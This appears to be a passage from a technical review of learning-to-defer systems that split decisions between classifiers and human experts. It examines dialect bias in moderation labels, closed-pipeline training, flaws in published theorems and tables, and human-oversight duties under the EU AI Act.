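Small committees did even worse. A committee needed about 60 members to match the classifier, but a working system may need fewer people. Only about ten of the 170 workers had labelled any given post, so if members were drawn without regard to who had labelled it, a committee of 60 would yield only three or four actual votes on average.

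### Can the reference labels measure dialect bias?

All these accuracies depend on labels from Davidson's crowd workers, who may have misread AAE themselves. Sap and colleagues found that the more a post in that dataset resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42).

They also trained a classifier on the data. Like the one in the 20-moderator simulation, it was more accurate on AAE than on other posts, with 94.3% accuracy against 87.5% for what they call white-aligned English. But it wrongly flagged 46.3% of non-offensive AAE posts, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. Both results are possible because the dataset contains so few harmless AAE posts. The two AAE figures imply that at most about 12% of the AAE test posts fell outside the "offensive" class. A system can therefore wrongly flag many of the harmless AAE posts and still be accurate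 on AAE overall. Mozannar and Sontag measured wrongful flags instead of accuracy and found their classifier biased against AAE.

So the 0.97 that minimax scored on AAE posts in the simulation gives little information about the people a moderation system is most likely to wrong. One remedy is to change the objective, and Diana and colleagues describe a version of their algorithm that caps each group's rate of wrongful flags while keeping total errors low. Minimising the worst group's rate alone would be pointless, since a system that never flags anything has a rate of zero. Keswani and colleagues say their framework can include other fairness criteria, but they tested only the two variants.

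A different objective doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Sap and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers whether posts could offend anyone. For AAE posts, 42.5% of answers were a clear yes when workers saw only the text. That fell to 33.1% when workers also saw the dialect and were told to treat it as a hint about the author's race. We can't tell from this which answers were right, but the label partly depends on what the annotator knows.

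This matters because the deferrer uses the same labels to learn which moderators to rely on. Suppose moderator A correctly reads an AAE post as friendly, but the reference label is "offensive". Training counts A's vote as a mistake and favours moderators who share the original annotators' misreading. The test labels contain the same errors, so measured accuracy rises. Minimax training could then make the system reproduce the bias more faithfully in both dialects.

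It is hard to say how far this happened in the Mechanical Turk study. Those workers saw a dialect label too, which might have made them more lenient than Davidson's annotators. But they didn't get the instructions about race, and whether a post contains profanity is a more factual question than whether it could offend someone. Their average accuracy was 76% on AAE posts and 78% on the others. This could mean that they read both dialects about equally well, or that they misread AAE in ways that matched errors in the reference labels.

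Dialect is also a rough stand-in for race. In data that Sap and colleagues examined, the model's estimate that a post is in AAE correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether its author reported being African American.

### Missing labels and uneven workloads

Each worker labelled 50 to 100 of the 1,471 posts, so about 94% of the possible worker-post pairs have no label. Keswani and colleagues say it isn't clear how many past decisions the deferrer needs to learn someone's strengths, and they suspect it had too few. They warn that their small sample doesn't represent Twitter, and that trained moderators would probably do better than Mechanical Turk workers.

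They also note that replacing an expert may mean retraining the system. *Learning to Defer to a Population* addresses this with a deferrer that adapts to a new expert using a small set of that expert's answers. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of training a deferrer. This statistical method gives each case a set of plausible labels rather than a single answer.

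*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) addresses the missing labels with a method that repeatedly estimates the labels each expert would have given and who should handle each case, then retrains its models on the completed data. The method was tested with two simulated experts on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. When 70% of the expert labels were removed, its summary score, which averages accuracy over different shares of cases handled by the classifier, fell from 75.4 to 71.2. The score of a simpler method that ignores missing experts fell to 67.7.

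It is unclear whether this would work on the Mechanical Turk data. Nguyen and colleagues tested their method with at most eight experts and 70% of labels missing, and it needs a separate model of each expert, which they admit scales badly. These models also predict each expert's decisions from the visible features alone, and Keswani's central assumption is that this usually can't be done accurately.

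In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of labels needed. For each training case, their algorithm picks one expert at random and consults that expert with a probability that depends on how much the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. On ten datasets, it matched the accuracy of a method that consults every expert, with less than 40% of the queries. But the experts were simulated, each perfect on one class and guessing on the rest, which makes their strengths unusually easy to learn. The algorithm also has to choose which expert labels each case, so it can help with a new study but can't supply labels missing from an old one.

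Workload is easier to control than it was in 2021. Nguyen and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum share of cases for each expert and for the classifier, and enforce these limits during training. They also tried adding a penalty to the loss, similar to Keswani's consultation cost. When they wanted the classifier to handle 20% of CIFAR-100 cases, it received none with a penalty weight of 1 and all of them with a weight of 50.

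They tested the workload limits on Chaoyang, a set of tissue images with three human experts who were 91%, 87% and 99% accurate. With the classifier handling about a quarter of the cases, training without limits sent 46% of all cases to the best expert and reached 97.4% accuracy. Giving the experts equal shares reduced accuracy to 96.4%. That loss seems acceptable, since overwork also causes errors. They cite a radiologist who misdiagnosed a case on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50.

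Dividing the work equally could harm a minority group more than others, because few people may serve it well. In the simulation with 20 moderators, only five were better at AAE, while 36% of the posts were in AAE. If each post went to one moderator and everyone had an equal share, those five could take only 25% of the posts. Even if the deferrer chose moderators as well as possible, nearly a third of AAE posts would go to someone biased against the dialect, unless the classifier handled them.

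## Training without known answers, and what deferral means for human oversight

The joint framework needs a correct answer for every training case, and often nobody has one. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to automate part of its hiring. The company has its own criteria, so no existing dataset fits and only its employees can label applicants. In 2022, Keswani and colleagues called this arrangement a *closed pipeline*, because the same fallible people supply the training labels and decide the cases that the classifier defers. Employees decide nearly everything at first, and the classifier takes over more cases as it learns.

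The simplest way to train such a system is to treat its own decisions as correct. For each applicant it draws a committee and takes the majority answer as the label. It then raises the weight of experts who gave that answer and lowers the weight of the others.

### Learning from its own decisions

Suppose 75% of the employees guess at random on applicants from group 0 and are always right about group 1, while the other 25% are always right about group 0 and guess at random on group 1. If each applicant goes to one random employee, accuracy is 0.875 for group 1 and 0.625 for group 0. Keswani and colleagues prove that a training step leaves this gap of 0.25 unchanged in expectation. With only one employee consulted, the decision always matches that employee's answer, so the system rewards the employee whether or not the answer is right.

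They claim this for any number of steps but prove it only for the first. The claim is true, because everyone starts with the same weight and the update ignores correctness, so the expected weights stay equal. In a single run, the weights can still drift far apart. An employee whose weight rises by luck is asked more often, which raises it further. One employee may end up deciding every case in group 0, with a three-in-four chance that it is someone who guesses.

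The result depends on asking only one person. Random guesses partly cancel out, so a random committee of five would be right on about 72% of group 0 cases. Accurate employees would also agree with the majority more often than guessers do, and training could learn from that agreement. But if most employees share a mistake, such as undervaluing the same applicants, a larger committee makes the wrong decision more reliably, and training penalises the few who were right.

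### Starting from a guess about who knows what

Keswani and colleagues' remedy is a *similarity function* (dSim in the papers), which scores from 0 to 1 how well each expert's background fits each category of cases. A company could compare an employee's field with the applicant's, and a platform could ask moderators which dialects they speak. Keswani and colleagues also suggest hand-labelling a few posts and checking which moderators judge similar posts correctly, but that requires some known answers.

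They propose two ways to use the scores. *Strict-Matching* first trains the deferrer on unlabelled cases until its weights roughly match the scores, then continues training on the system's own decisions. *Smooth-Matching* keeps the scores as a separate prior and mixes them with what the deferrer has learned:

$$\mu\,D_{\text{prior}} + (1-\mu)\,D_{\text{learned}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{T_d}{t+T_d}$$

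Here $t$ is the number of cases so far and $T_d$ is a constant that sets how slowly the prior fades. The two parts count equally when $t = T_d$.

If the scores in the hiring example give mismatched employees a quarter of the weight of matched ones, accuracy starts at about 0.79 for group 0 and 0.96 for group 1, and the gap falls from 0.25 to about 0.18. Reducing the gap to 0.10 would require giving mismatched employees only about a tenth of the weight of matched ones.

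The paper's lower bound for this gap is wrong. The bound is $\gamma/2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of mismatched employees relative to matched ones. With equal weights ($\gamma = 1$), it is 0.5, twice the true gap. The error comes from a minus sign that becomes a plus in the proof.

Keswani and colleagues also state a theorem that the most accurate expert gains weight if the prior already favours that expert. The proof doesn't use the expert's accuracy. It assumes a committee of one, and training then strengthens the prior by giving more weight to whichever expert is asked. An expert who is always wrong would gain just as much weight if the prior favoured them.

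A second theorem is meant to show that training can discover good experts whom the prior underrates, as long as their starting weight is above a certain threshold. It can't be correct as stated. If all experts are perfect and start with equal weights, they are all above the threshold, so every expert's weight would have to increase in expectation. That is impossible because the weights sum to one.

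### The 2022 experiments

The first test used 2,000 points, half orange and half blue. As in the 2021 cluster test, a classifier could learn the orange labels but not the blue ones. One simulated expert was always right on orange points and 20% accurate on blue ones, and the other was the reverse. For each point, the prior gave a score of 0.6 to the expert who was always right on that color and 0.4 to the other. Strict-Matching reached an accuracy of 0.92 in a single run, with the classifier deciding about 80% of the orange points. Smooth-Matching reached at most about 0.75. When the prior scored both experts equally, accuracy was 0.60, the same as letting either expert decide everything.

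Even a prior of 0.6 against 0.4 is enough to decide the outcome when everyone votes, because the expert with 0.6 outweighs the other expert and the classifier's small starting weight combined. As long as the deferrer can recognise the colours, the right expert decides every case and the first training labels are all correct.

The second test used the Twitter posts from the earlier simulation and 40 simulated moderators. Thirty were better at non-AAE posts and ten at AAE posts, and each was 30 percentage points less accurate on the other dialect. The prior favoured only two moderators for each dialect, and committees of five made the decisions.

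| Method | Overall | AAE | Non-AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random committee | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Strict-Matching | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Smooth-Matching | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The preprint reverses the two dialect columns, almost certainly by mistake. Under its design, a random committee should be right on about 88% of non-AAE posts and 66% of AAE posts. The preprint also gives the share of AAE posts as 64%, but that is the share of non-AAE posts in this dataset.

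With the labels corrected, both algorithms improved results on the dialect that most moderators misread. But the 2021 method reached about 0.70 on that dialect when trained without a prior, so the prior added only about two points, less than the reported spread of five. Strict-Matching narrowed the gap further when the prior favoured more of the good moderators.

### The published version

The version that Keswani and colleagues published in 2023 has no classifier and assigns cases only among people. It therefore doesn't test whether a classifier could learn from the hiring company's employees and gradually take over, which is the company's main hope. It omits the simulation with 40 moderators and repeats the faulty bound and both theorems.

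Its cluster test uses 10,000 points in three colours and three experts. Each expert is always right on a different colour and 20% accurate on the other two. The majority is right on only 36% of points, so a system that learns from the majority learns mostly from wrong labels. For each point, the prior gave 0.7 to the expert who is always right on that colour and 0.15 to each of the others.

The other test used real people's answers. About 1,000 annotators had labelled 25,500 comments from news sites for a study by Goyal and colleagues. Roughly a third identified as LGBTQ, a third identified as African American, and a third were in a control group. The task was to detect attacks on a person's identity, and the prior favoured annotators who belonged to the group a comment was about. Keswani and colleagues measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They defined the right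 answer in two ways: as the majority view of a separate set of annotators, and as the majority view of five annotators from the group concerned.

| Method | Clusters (accuracy) | Comments, general majority (AUC) | Comments, group's own majority (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth-Matching | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Strict-Matching | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 2021 method without a prior | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
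| Two older allocation methods | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.64 and 0.66 |

The cluster results show how much a good prior helps when most experts are wrong about most cases. Picking an expert at random would give 0.47, and none of the methods without a prior did much better. But the prior was good enough that anyone who knew a point's colour could get 1.00 by choosing the expert with the highest score, so the system mostly had to learn to recognise colours.

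Smooth-Matching now beats Strict-Matching, reversing the 2022 result. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to its use of the prior throughout training, not just at the start. But the settings also changed, so these tests don't show which algorithm is better. Smooth-Matching's learning rate was 100 times that of Strict-Matching, and $T_d$ was 10,000, so the prior always kept at least half its weight. In 2022, the prior's weight had fallen to about a quarter.

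On the comments, Smooth-Matching had a small lead when the general majority defined the right answer and a larger one when the group's own majority did. The larger lead is hard to interpret because the system could defer to one of the five people whose votes defined the right answer, and the prior steered it towards them. Keswani and colleagues call this a minor artifact, but it could be substantial, since even if all five people flipped coins, each would match the majority of the five 69% of the time.

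The prior also kept at least 98% of the weight throughout this test, because $T_d$ was one million and there were about 18,000 training comments. The result is therefore mainly evidence about asking members of the group concerned, and provides little evidence about learning from the system's own decisions.

### Errors that reach nobody

Hotline staff in Allegheny County handled every call, so they had a chance to notice a wrong score. In a deferral system, people see only the cases that the deferrer sends them. If the classifier is wrong about a case and the deferrer leaves the decision to it, no person reviews the error. Keswani and colleagues don't discuss this risk, but it follows from the design, and a closed pipeline makes it worse. If employees undervalue some kind of applicant early on, the classifier can learn from their decisions to undervalue those applicants too, and then decide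 their cases without human review. The risk was small in the 2021 moderation simulation only because people still saw nearly every post.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem with a language model and a queue of human experts. The model gives each answer a confidence level, for example by answering several times and counting how often its answers agree. The system has to learn how accurate the model is at each level, but it finds out whether an answer was right only if it sends the question to an expert. If early luck makes a level look reliable, the system accepts further answers at that level and never gets the feedback that would correct its estimate.

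Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as reviews come in. It sends a question to the queue if the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for a review, including the delay it causes for others. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a review. The system then defers whenever it estimates accuracy below 90%. If a long queue raises the review penalty to 4, the threshold drops to 60%, and the system gives more doubtful answers without review.

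This prevents premature trust but leaves two gaps. Accuracy at each level is an average, so a confident error at a mostly reliable level still goes unreviewed. Saketos and colleagues also assume that accuracy doesn't change over time and that experts are always right. If the model got worse at a level the system already trusted, no reviews would reveal it. A simple safeguard would be to send people a small random sample of the cases the system would otherwise decide alone.

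Fixing the amount of human work in advance doesn't solve this either. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trains a system that can rely on the AI, one expert, or both together, and penalizes it if the AI decides less than a chosen share of cases alone. With three simulated experts on CIFAR-100, its accuracy averaged over different shares was 88.9%, against 81.2% for the next best method. With three real pathologists, it led by only one percentage point.

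The penalty limits how much work people do but doesn't guarantee them any. Nguyen and colleagues' later method sets minimum and maximum workloads, so it can guarantee people a share of the cases. But the system still selects those cases, and it does so to improve accuracy, not to check the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues' method, like a closed pipeline, trains without ground truth. It combines the annotators' labels with the classifier's predictions into a consensus and keeps the cases where confidence is above 0.5. A mistake most annotators share can therefore become a training label here too.

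### What the deferrer assumes about people

A deferrer is trained on the assumption that people will be as accurate on future cases as they were on past ones. In Keswani and colleagues' experiments, real people labelled the posts and comments before the system chose whom to consult, so nobody worked through a stream of cases that an AI had passed to them. People might do worse on such a stream because it contains harder cases, or better because they know to take care. The hotline and bail studies don't settle this, since people there saw the model's scores and were not handling cases deferred to them.

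The deferrer also doesn't distinguish bias from inexperience, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose two employees each judge about 60% of engineering applicants correctly. The first knows little about engineering, and the second knows the field but underrates women. If their errors look alike in the available features, the system will send both fewer engineering applicants. That may be enough for accurate decisions, but the company would want to train the first employee and address the second's prejudice.

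Staff changes are another difficulty. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving a new expert a starting weight from the similarity function and letting training adjust it. Removing an expert is harder, because the deferrer has learned to rely on that person. A larger committee can compensate only if other members are good at the same kinds of cases.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* avoids the problem because it has no trained deferrer. If only one label is plausible for a case, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it asks the expert who has been best at telling the plausible labels apart. Adding or removing an expert only requires adding or removing that person's record, which was 140 labelled images per expert in one test and 800 in another. The records must include correct answers, though, so the method as it stands doesn't work in a closed pipeline.

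Even one person may not have a single stable answer to some decisions. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements. If a system were trained on their first answers, a considered change of mind would be scored as an error. The sample is small and the participants weren't transplant specialists, so the study doesn't show how often professionals would change their minds or feel unsure. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful for kidney allocation, and 17 wanted it used cautiously and with significant human oversight.

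### Human oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including recruitment tools. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor its operation, detect anomalies, override its output in any particular situation, and stop it. These duties apply as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

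The article doesn't require a person to review every decision, so it seems to leave room for deferral. But deferral alone probably wouldn't satisfy it. Someone who sees only the deferred cases can't easily detect anomalies in the others, and one member of a five-person committee can't override the result, because the other four can outvote them. A company would probably need a separate overseer with access to all the cases and the power to reverse decisions.

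The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so a deferrer couldn't skip them. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses too much on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Deferral gives designers one way to address the bias, since an expert can judge a case without seeing the classifier's answer.

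None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared. High-risk systems in use before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
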